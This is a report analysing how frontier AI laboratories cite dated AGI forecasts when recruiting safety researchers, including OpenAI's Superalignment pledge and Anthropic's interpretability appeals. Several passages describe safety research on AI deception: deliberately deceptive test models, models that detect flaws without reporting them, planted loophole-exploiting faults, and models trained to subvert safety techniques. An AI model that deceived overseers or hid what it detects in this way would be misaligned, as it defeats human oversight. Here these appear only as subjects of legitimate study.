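# Claims of Imminent AGI in the Recruitment of Safety Researchers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

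## The laboratories, their safety teams and the kinds of hiring text

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often called frontier laboratories, build some of the most capable general AI models. Each also employs researchers to keep such models from causing severe harm. People qualified for these jobs can find well-paid work elsewhere, so the companies have to persuade them to join. One recurring argument is that AI may outdo human experts within a few years, so the work to make it safe has to happen soon. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has made the same argument. The strength of the argument depends on what the companies claimed, how they worded it and what kind of text it appeared in.

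### The companies and their safety teams

DeepMind is the oldest of the three laboratories. Its founders started it in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in 2015. According to VentureBeat, seven OpenAI employees broke away in 2021 over concerns about AI safety and formed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A safety team does several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend, including on tasks where no human can check the result. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, which is hard because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. Other staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and build defences against such misuse. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist,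 Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from early 2026, lists sample projects that include training language models to subvert the team's own safety techniques and measuring how well they do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar exercise in an April 2025 essay. One group deliberately planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several other groups had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

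Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. OpenAI has called the split between the two a false dichotomy and said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. A safety researcher also joins a company that mostly does other things. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed interpretability and alignment posts, but most openings were for jobs such as training larger models, designing data centres, accounting, and selling to banks and government departments.

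Employers describe safety researchers as scarce. For the alignment post, Anthropic wanted significant engineering experience, some record in empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research, and offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Teams that make models more powerful compete for many of the same people. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that their team at DeepMind encourages members to advise outside researchers, partly as an investment in the field. Many of the people it advised now work full-time on safety, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The laboratories seem to have enough applicants but too few who meet the standards the laboratories set. Farquhar and Shah describe a process in which a fairly small number of candidates reach the main interviews and a very small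 number reach the last stage.

### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with the average worker or the best one.

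In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei calls AGI an imprecise term that has picked up too much science fiction and hype, and he writes "powerful AI" instead. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It independently carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

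Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI used the term when it recruited for its Superalignment team in 2023. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it chose the word over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". Farquhar and Shah also distinguish the two. They say that much of their team's work aims at systems with roughly human "raw intelligence" that speed up progress through other advantages, such as working fast, and that this does not mean a focus on superintelligence.

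Two people who both say "AGI by 2027" may be predicting different things. Suppose one has the definition in OpenAI's charter in mind and the other has Amodei's "country of geniuses". If a company releases a system at the end of 2027 that does most paid jobs slightly better than the people who hold them now, but cannot match a leading scientist, only the first person was right. If the system instead outthinks Nobel laureates but is of little use for plumbing, nursing or building work, the second person was right, and whether the first was also right depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical.

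News coverage also changes the labels attached to claims. Amodei's 2024 essay gave a date for powerful AI. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, made this a claim about AGI, although the article noted that only "some might call" it that. Fast Company (2024) described the essay as being about superintelligence. A reader of both articles could easily have mistaken one prediction for two.

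### Four kinds of recruiting text

This report treats any text that asks its readers to apply for a job as a recruiting text. Those related to safety work fall into four kinds, which differ considerably in how much they deal with dates.

Job advertisements appear on company careers pages and job boards, and describe the work, pay and requirements. Anthropic's Alignment Science advertisement is a typical example. It lists research topics, sample projects and requirements, and says that interviews are in Python and that staff must spend at least a quarter of their working time in the office. It refers to "powerful future systems" and to models surpassing human-level intelligence in various domains, but gives no year by which any of this might happen. Advertisements can still use strong language, as in Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), which has AGI in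 the job title.

Researchers write team hiring posts themselves and publish them on blogs or forums that people in the field already read. Farquhar and Shah assume that their readers know how safety teams at AI companies differ from other safety work, so they skip that explanation. They focus on how their own team differs from those at Anthropic and OpenAI, and state that they do so to select candidates who like its approach. Because such posts are meant to sort people who are already interested, they are a good place to find out what a team believes. Farquhar and Shah include the belief that AGI "might come soon", but give no year.

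When a company announces a new team, it addresses the press, rivals and policymakers as well as possible recruits. The main example is the launch of Superalignment, when OpenAI claimed that superintelligence could arrive this decade. OpenAI told successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. These researchers may not have come across the case for urgency before, so the company had a reason to make it in the announcement.

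Executive essays reach the widest audience, and recruiting may be a small part of their purpose. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei's April 2025 essay, addresses researchers, rival companies and governments. It asks governments for light transparency rules and export controls on chips, and asks other laboratories to spend more on interpretability. Only one sentence links to Anthropic's research vacancies. But the essay also warns that a country of geniuses could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027", so a reader who follows the link to the undated job advertisement may well connect the job with those dates.

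Someone who read only the advertisements would conclude that dates play hardly any part in what the laboratories tell applicants, while someone who read only the essays would think that every applicant is told how soon to expect AGI. What an applicant has taken in by the interview depends on how they came to apply, which can't be determined from the texts alone.

### How to read a dated claim

A dated claim is a statement that AGI, powerful AI or superintelligence may arrive by a named year or within a stated period. Its meaning depends on which of these is predicted, the year or period given, and how much certainty the verb expresses.

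The verb is the easiest part of these claims to overlook. "Could", "plausible" and "as soon as" name a possibility, while "expect" and "likely" normally mean that the speaker thinks the event more probable than not. "As soon as 2027" gives the early end of a range, and the speaker's median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, may be much later. A researcher who gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and has a median of 2035 can honestly say that it could come as soon as 2027. So can a researcher who gives it a 60% chance by the end of 2027. But their forecasts imply nearly opposite advice for someone deciding whether to finish a doctorate before taking a job.

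In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI was not certain to arrive within one to two years, but that there was "a decent chance" it would, and "a very strong chance" it would arrive in the next few. A careful summary includes both claims. Fortune (2026) wrote that such systems "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years". That phrase fairly reports the weaker claim but leaves out the stronger one, which should arguably matter more to somebody planning a career.

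In a passage on AI policy, Amodei wrote that if the scaling laws continue for another year or two, "we are likely to get" powerful AI. The scaling laws are the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. The "likely" applies only if that trend holds. A reader who gives the trend a 60% chance of holding and takes "likely" to mean 75% would put the chance of powerful AI by this route at 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. Other routes might add to that, but the sentence alone does not bring this reader's estimate to 50%.

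The year can also slip when a speaker gives a distance instead of a date. In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though he added that it could take much longer. In January 2026 he put it at as little as one to two years away, which makes 2027 the early end. The distance had stayed roughly the same, but the date had moved about a year later. This doesn't make the first forecast unreasonable, because an early possibility may not happen. But a forecaster who says "could" is very hard to prove wrong, and if the early end keeps moving, readers have some reason to give the next one lower odds. "Soon", as Farquhar and Shah use it, is even harder to check because it names no period.

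### The urgency argument for joining

Put together, the recruiting texts suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI, powerful AI or superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. Researchers must do the work that makes it safe before it arrives.
3. They can do that work best inside a frontier laboratory.
4. One more qualified person makes a difference.

So a qualified person should join a laboratory's safety team now.

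This is a reconstruction. Recruiters usually press some of the steps and leave the others to the reader, and the steps need separate support.

Premise 1 is the claim with a date, and it may be enough for that date to be possible. If the harm would be grave enough, a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 is a reason to prepare. It is a much weaker reason to drop everything this year, and the case for the "now" in the conclusion depends on how probable the early date is.

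Amodei's essay on interpretability is the clearest source for premise 2. He describes a race between interpretability and AI progress. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability can reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, but he worries that AI is moving too fast to leave that much time. However, he compares the earliest date he considers possible for powerful AI with a range for interpretability that he would bet on. The essay does not give a date for powerful AI that he would bet on, so it is unclear whether the gap would shrink if both estimates were equally confident.

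Farquhar and Shah support premise 3 by pointing out that a laboratory has the newest models, information about how the company produced them, and a great deal of computing power, all of which others lack. OpenAI's remark about its most capable models also supports the premise. But both hiring texts from 2025 and 2026 describe safety work that people can do outside a laboratory. Amodei calls interpretability a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because many parts of it do not need huge computing resources, and he says the field needs many more such researchers. Farquhar and Shah write that some of their own project ideas gain little from being inside a laboratory and can go better outside. Premise 3 seems to hold for only some safety work, so whether it applies depends on the kind of research a person wants to do.

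Premise 4 is the one most often left vague. Farquhar and Shah think it plausible that much of their team's work would not have been done without the team, and believe that more people would speed it up. The first claim is about the whole team, whereas a single applicant adds only the difference between having them in the post and having the next choice, or nobody. That difference is large if the laboratory would otherwise leave the post empty for want of anyone good enough, and small if the runner-up is nearly as good. The number of people the laboratories turn away is not enough to tell which case holds.

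Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the new recruit not helping the laboratory reach powerful AI sooner. Applicants cannot take this for granted, given OpenAI's view that safety and capabilities advance together.

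## OpenAI and the Superalignment team: superintelligence "this decade"

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and its chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team in a blog post on 5 July 2023. They would lead the team together. They warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction, said that OpenAI had no solution for controlling it, and asked machine-learning researchers and engineers to apply. The post included a forecast, a project deadline and a promise of resources, any of which could fail while the others held.

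### Forecast, deadline and compute promise

OpenAI forecast that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", which most naturally means by the end of 2029 or 2030. In a footnote, it said it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it was aiming at superintelligence, the harder target, rather than AGI. An applicant could infer that OpenAI's leaders took seriously the possibility of superintelligence by about 2030, but not how likely they thought it was.

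OpenAI set the team a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027. It called this goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety communities.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike said the team picked four years because the goal was ambitious but felt achievable, and because a solution by then would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. He did not derive the deadline from OpenAI's forecast. If the team met its deadline, it would have about two and a half years to spare if superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, but would be too late if it arrived in 2026. Leike allowed for that case and said the team would then have to adapt its plan.

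OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over the next four years. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that a company uses to train and run its models. Leike told Filan that the pledge meant 20% of all the compute OpenAI could already use or had on order. He thought it plausible that this share exceeded all other investments in alignment combined.

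The easily missed phrase "to date" means the promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the promise was worth 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI secured another 900 units by July 2027, those 20 units would be 2% of the total, while someone who expected 20% of all its compute would expect 200 units.

Press coverage quickly blurred the claims. Two days after the launch, *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (Crouse, 2023) treated it as a hiring call and reported that the team would get 20% of OpenAI's "total compute power". The line under the headline said OpenAI predicted "human-like" machine intelligence within ten years. The article thus described a weaker technology, a later date and a potentially much larger promise of compute than OpenAI had offered.

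### An automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's main method for aligning models in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. For systems much smarter than their raters, OpenAI proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work out how to align stronger systems.

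Leike told Filan that he wanted to hand over 99% or 99.9% of the team's tasks to AI. If people keep only 1% of the work, the same staff can get up to 100 times as much done. The team had already tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research, but Leike said it was not smart enough to be very useful.

It is hard to know whether to trust such a system. Leike relied on judging alignment research being easier than doing it, just as recognising a good paper is easier than writing one. A second model can make judging easier still, for instance by pointing out a bug in code so that a person only has to confirm it. The team could test this by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and measuring how often people found it with and without the model's help. It could also train the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, and compare how often it succeeded with how often it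 mentioned the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would mean that the model could detect problems it was not reporting. Finally, the team would train a deceptive model with a harmless goal, such as getting a person to use a certain catchphrase, and see whether the team's methods caught the deception.

The schedule explains why OpenAI wanted recruits straight away. Leike worked backwards from July 2027. His plan was for the automated researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, provided models had become capable enough. By mid-2025 the team was supposed to know which techniques could align it, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. That left about two years for the open research questions. Someone who spent 2023 to 2025 finishing a doctorate would have arrived just as the need for new ideas was falling.

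Another reason for haste was that an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more powerful. Leike thought it reasonably likely that progress would then become very fast, but he expected a delay of a few months, because training a large new model takes that long. The alignment team could use the system in the meantime. The automated researcher would therefore matter most during this short period, and tests of whether it could be trusted would have to be ready beforehand.

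Filan objected that an AI good enough to solve alignment would need creativity, planning and a deep understanding of how AI systems deceive people. If OpenAI could make such a system safe, he wondered what would be left for it to solve. Leike answered that the system could do small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, without pursuing long-term goals of its own. It also didn't have to compete in a market, so OpenAI could accept a less capable version that it trusted more. This answer is reasonable for writing code and running experiments but less convincing for choosing a line of research, since people would reward the suggestions that looked good to them. Filan worried that the process might train AI to be persuasive rather than right. Leike called that a valid concern and hoped to measure how serious it was. Part of the recruits' job would therefore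 be to find out whether the plan's central assumption held.

The team was small despite the talk of needing the world's best minds. In July 2023 Leike said it had about 20 people, expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. The plan was to expand the research by running more copies of the AI, which made compute part of the research plan. Leike presented the 20% compute promise as assurance that the chips would be available when the team needed them.

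### The departures of 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member and one of the team's two leaders, voted for the dismissal. Staff rebelled and Altman came back. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in directing the team after that. In December the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one.

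Sutskever formally left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts. The project had run for ten of its planned 48 months.

According to an Associated Press story in Editor & Publisher, Leike wrote in public posts that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place to do his research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities for quite some time. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. In the same posts he still conveyed urgency, telling OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity that their work called for.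 His complaint was with the third step in the urgency argument for joining, that OpenAI was the place to do the work.

Other safety staff left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. In May Kahn counted at least six departures from various safety teams besides Leike's and Sutskever's. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, and Collin Burns, who had led Superalignment's work on how models generalize from easy problems to hard ones. Leike's and Kokotajlo's stated reasons are better evidence than the number of departures, because researchers also leave for better offers or to work on a different subject.

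### What became of the 20%

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team received far less through the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

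The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the trouble got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, and some attributed this to the loss of Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments about compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, partly because leaving on bad terms could cost them their equity, but Leike made the complaint about compute under his own name. OODA Loop carried an account by a team member who said OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised amount, though this person may have been one of Kahn's sources. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a later New Yorker investigation, the team received 1–2% of compute. This fits the earlier reports, but the figure is second-hand and it is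 unclear what total it refers to.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the last year. If OpenAI intended the last option, it cannot have broken the promise before July 2027. Late spending would have suited part of Leike's plan, since the team would need the most compute once it had automated researchers to run. He also told Filan that the team still had to work out how to spend its share wisely. Late spending is much harder to reconcile with the refused requests. Leike had been optimistic that the team could get more than its 20% if it found good uses for it.

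OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than working out in theory how to make future ones safe. Superalignment had been meant to focus on future models, and Leike had described its subject as "a problem that we don't have yet".

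That summer, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. The footnotes to their letter cite both the launch post and Kahn's article (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to spend 20% on safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). On 1 August, in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

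Altman had a point that OpenAI never promised the whole 20% to Leike and Sutskever's team. In the launch post, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said that it expected many teams to contribute. But it did promise the compute to superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it has replaced the original promise with an easier one. Altman also dropped the words "secured to date", so it is unclear which compute the 20% refers to.

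OpenAI may therefore be able to keep the literal promise, and nobody outside the company can check without seeing how it divides its compute. But the promise failed for the people it recruited, who had been told that compute would back their research. By most accounts, managers kept turning down their requests for it until the team ceased to exist.

### OpenAI's job advertisements give no dates

OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Superalignment* omits the forecast, the deadline and the 20% compute pledge that OpenAI announced when it launched the team. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly smarter than humans and mentions a wish to spend vast amounts of compute on automating alignment research. An applicant who found the job on a recruitment site, rather than through the launch post, would not have seen the dates.

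OpenAI's later safety advertisements also give no date for AGI, although some convey more urgency than others. In late 2025 the company looked for a head of preparedness to run its system for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Head of Preparedness*, the company wrote only that it expected model capabilities to continue to increase. The "tight timelines" in the list of requirements refer to delivering work quickly, not to the arrival of AGI. Altman was more dramatic, warning that the job would be stressful, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*.

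In 2026 OpenAI's job advertisements discussed distant and near risks in different tones. In *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, which was online in June, OpenAI described the team's task as understanding the risks of future AGI "far in advance of when they can pose harm". It wanted people who were already thinking about these problems "night and day" and named reducing existential risk as an aim. The advertisement could be read as a claim that there is still time or as a reason to hurry.

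OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, online in October, comes closest to the 2023 pitch. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. OpenAI described the work as urgent and wanted help preparing for accelerated AI development that "may culminate in recursive self-improvement". The new employee would prepare for risks that might not exist yet, choose the work most useful to start right now, track how far AI has automated the jobs of OpenAI's own technical staff, and possibly help the team expand quickly. The word "may" and the emphasis on starting early recall Leike's case, but the listing gives no year.

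By contrast, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, online in November, does not mention superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that it concentrates on risks it can quantify, which is close to the approach Altman and Brockman set out after Leike resigned. Some of the listed duties still resemble Superalignment's. The new employee would work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people check what other AI systems do), which was also the first project in the Superalignment advertisement. Another duty is to design new ways of using AI in alignment research, and the older advertisement had almost the same line, with "LLMs" (large language models) in place of "AI".

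### The March 2028 target

OpenAI continued to give dates, but to the general public. Asked in an October 2025 livestream when AGI would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead offered the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Information reported that in the same broadcast Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said he expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal, and repeated the March 2028 target.

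The automated AI researcher resembles the one that Leike wanted to build. OpenAI says it will work under human supervision to advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Leike wanted his only for alignment and left the task of making models more capable to others. So the date OpenAI gave recruits in 2023 was a deadline for finishing the safety work, while the 2028 date is for a more powerful system that OpenAI itself is trying to build and that safety researchers have to be ready for. Someone who joined at the end of 2026 and expected OpenAI to meet the target would have about 15 months to prepare. But a target is weaker evidence about the future than a forecast, because companies often set targets that they expect to miss.

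In the same livestream, Pachocki said it was possible that deep learning systems were less than a decade away from superintelligence, according to a TechCrunch report preserved in Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. That period runs to October 2035, about five years beyond "this decade". His statement is compatible with the 2023 forecast but easier to satisfy. He might have been expected to repeat the forecast if OpenAI's leaders still held it, so his wording is weak evidence that they had become less confident. The forecast hasn't failed, because the decade has more than three years left. Even if superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2030, that would not strictly refute the forecast, which said only that it "could" arrive by then.

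The July 2027 deadline looks less likely to be met. On Leike's schedule, the automated alignment researcher should have been mostly finished by mid-2026. That September, OpenAI announced a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI does not plan to have the full researcher until March 2028, eight months after the deadline for solving the whole problem with such a system's help. Leike had allowed for a delay if models turned out less capable than the plan required, and he thought this would be tolerable because the danger would come later too. Someone may still solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027 in another way, but OpenAI's own timetable now makes it very unlikely that the approach it offered its recruits will succeed by then.

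When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed the deadline, Leike said the team would have to tell the public, because "we are accountable to that goal". Leike and Sutskever have both left OpenAI, and the team no longer exists, so it is unclear who would make that statement in 2027.

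## Anthropic: powerful AI "as soon as 2026 or 2027"

Jan Leike and Collin Burns had both left OpenAI by August 2024. They moved to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave earlier dates than OpenAI's "this decade". Anthropic later listed them among the possible mentors in an advertisement for a research fellowship with a closing date of 12 January 2026. The earlier dates appeared in Amodei's essays and in a submission to the US government, but not in the fellowship advertisement.

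### From "the coming decade" to "late 2026 or early 2027"

Anthropic's claims about timing started out cautious. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published four months before OpenAI launched Superalignment, Anthropic compared the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and wrote that this impact could start to arrive soon, "perhaps in the coming decade". It also conceded that almost everyone who had ever said such a thing about their own work had been wrong.

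Anthropic explained its reasoning in a footnote. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and the best models of 2023 had used perhaps 50 times as much as GPT-3. Anthropic expected another 1,000-fold increase over the following five years. Under the scaling laws, gains depend on the multiple by which compute grows, so the coming jump would be about a quarter larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (three factors of ten against 2.4). Many people at Anthropic felt that a jump of this size could bring human-level performance on most tasks. The company called this informed intuition and concluded that publicly available facts supported a "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade, or by March 2033.

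That 10% is a lower bound, so the statement is consistent with estimates of 12% or 70%. Anthropic also said it tended to think its overall picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but gave no timeframe. The estimate ignored improvements in algorithms, so it was probably too low. Anthropic's post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers were already interested in AI safety as a career.

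In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. Anthropic restated this claim twice in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on a national AI plan. In its submission, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But on its website, Anthropic summarized the submission as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay.

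The summary misstated Amodei's essay by changing "could" to "expect", dropping "as soon as" and leaving a window of roughly half a year. Fast Company reported the essay more accurately than Anthropic did, as a claim that strong AI "could show up as early as 2026". Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic made a firmer claim about a longer period, stating that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

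The three statements are consistent, since someone can be sure of powerful AI by 2029, expect it by early 2027 and think it possible by late 2026. But a company that really expected it by early 2027, and was asking the government for quick action, would have had little reason to say only that it "could" arrive around then. The most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the summary shortened the sentence without noticing how much the meaning changed. An applicant who found the web page but not the submission, and took it at face value, would still have expected powerful AI in less than two years, which is too short for most doctorates.

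The definition had also loosened a little. Amodei had described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, whereas in the submission Anthropic described one that matched or exceeded such a person across most disciplines. Anthropic also left the millions of fast copies out of its list of properties. Both changes make an early date easier to meet.

### *The Urgency of Interpretability* as a recruiting text

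Amodei's April 2025 essay best shows how the dated claim and the job invitation fit together, because it contains both. He started from the premise that people cannot stop the technology but can still steer it. Steering is hard, he argued, because developers do not understand why a model does what it does. They can question the model, but a deceptive one would give a reassuring answer. In a footnote, he compared this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

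Interpretability researchers would look inside the model instead. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan that could reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power. He wanted developers to be very hesitant about training models on the scan's results, because a clean scan would then no longer count as independent evidence.

He said the field had made real progress. Anthropic's researchers had learned to identify features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. They had found more than 30 million in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion. They had also begun to trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers the one for Texas, which helps trigger the one for Austin. They had found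 only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. A prospective recruit could conclude that the methods worked and that nearly all of the work was still to be done.

Amodei then contrasted his five-to-ten-year bet on interpretability with a "country of geniuses" that could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027". Just after that, he asked researchers in companies, universities and non-profits to help win the race by working directly on interpretability, and said it felt like "an ideal time to join the field".

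He called it an ideal time to join because recent results on circuits had opened up many research directions at once. That would be a good reason to join even if powerful AI were twenty years away. The predicted dates support a different claim, that the work has to be finished soon. Both reasons favour joining in 2025, so a reader can easily miss that they are separate. The difference matters for someone who could do better work after two more years of study. The dates are a reason for that person not to wait, but the open research directions are one only if other people would have explored the best of them by then.

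Amodei also said Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". His bet was for five to ten years from April 2025, which means 2030 to 2035. The goal may be narrower than the bet, which was on a tool that works on "even very advanced AI". In that case, Anthropic could meet its goal in 2027 and still lack a scan that works on a country of geniuses. If the goal does cover such systems, Anthropic was aiming to finish at least three years before its chief executive would bet on success.

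OpenAI had set a higher bar for its July 2027 deadline by promising evidence that would convince other researchers. Anthropic named no test and did not say which models it had in mind, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it succeeded. The goal was still concrete for a new recruit, since someone who read the essay in April 2025 and started work that autumn had about 15 to 27 months, depending on whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year.

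Much of Amodei's appeal was for interpretability work outside Anthropic. He urged rival laboratories to spend more on it, warning that Anthropic would try to turn its lead in the field into a commercial advantage, particularly with customers who need explanations for decisions. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups. Besides academics and independent researchers, Amodei hoped to attract neuroscientists, because data from artificial neurons is much easier to collect than data from living ones. In a footnote, he complained about reports that a major conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext. He mentioned only afterwards that Anthropic's interpretability team was hiring research scientists and engineers.

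The essay is therefore not a disguised job advertisement, since someone who believed all of it could reasonably have gone to a university or a rival. But a larger field also benefits Anthropic, which can hire from it later, as it hired many of the people DeepMind's safety team had advised. Amodei had both a public-spirited and a self-interested reason for his request, and the essay can't show how much each mattered to him.

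He also treated the date as something governments could change. He argued that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building truly powerful AI. That would be a long lead, since the early end of his forecast was only one or two years away.

### The job advertisements give no year

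Anthropic's formal job advertisements had a different tone from the essay. In the January 2026 copy of its Alignment Science advertisement, Anthropic explained "powerful future systems" by capability level, as systems like those it would place at AI Safety Level 3 or 4, and did not say when it expected them. These levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter precautions to more dangerous models.

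The topics overlap heavily with those of Superalignment. One of the seven is automated alignment research, the core of Leike's plan at OpenAI. Another is safeguards research, which includes defences against attacks that get around a model's restrictions. The team also works with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. By March 2026 Anthropic had raised the pay range but had not changed the description of the work, even though Amodei had published a more urgent essay in January. The closest the application form comes to a forecast is a remark that AI will have "a transformative impact on the world", which introduces the rules for using Claude in applications.

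Anthropic's London version of the advertisement is less urgent still. The company was hiring there "opportunistically" for two of the research topics. Because it was prioritizing its San Francisco teams, it warned that candidates might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. A company may have good reasons to grow a team in one place first, but a qualified person in London might reasonably doubt the fourth step of the urgency argument for joining, that one more researcher would make much difference.

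The fellowship was for people who wanted to move into the field, with or without previous experience. It offered them four months on a research project under a mentor, a weekly stipend and about $15,000 a month for compute. More than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and more than 40% had received a full-time offer. In its pitch, Anthropic said it was looking for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", but it did not say when it expected powerful AI to arrive.

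The programme offered two cohorts, starting in May and July 2026, so the second would finish around November. On the timeline in the March 2025 web summary, participants would be training for a new career until powerful AI was about to arrive. The programme makes much more sense if Anthropic also gave considerable weight to later dates, or expected plenty of safety work to remain after powerful AI appeared.

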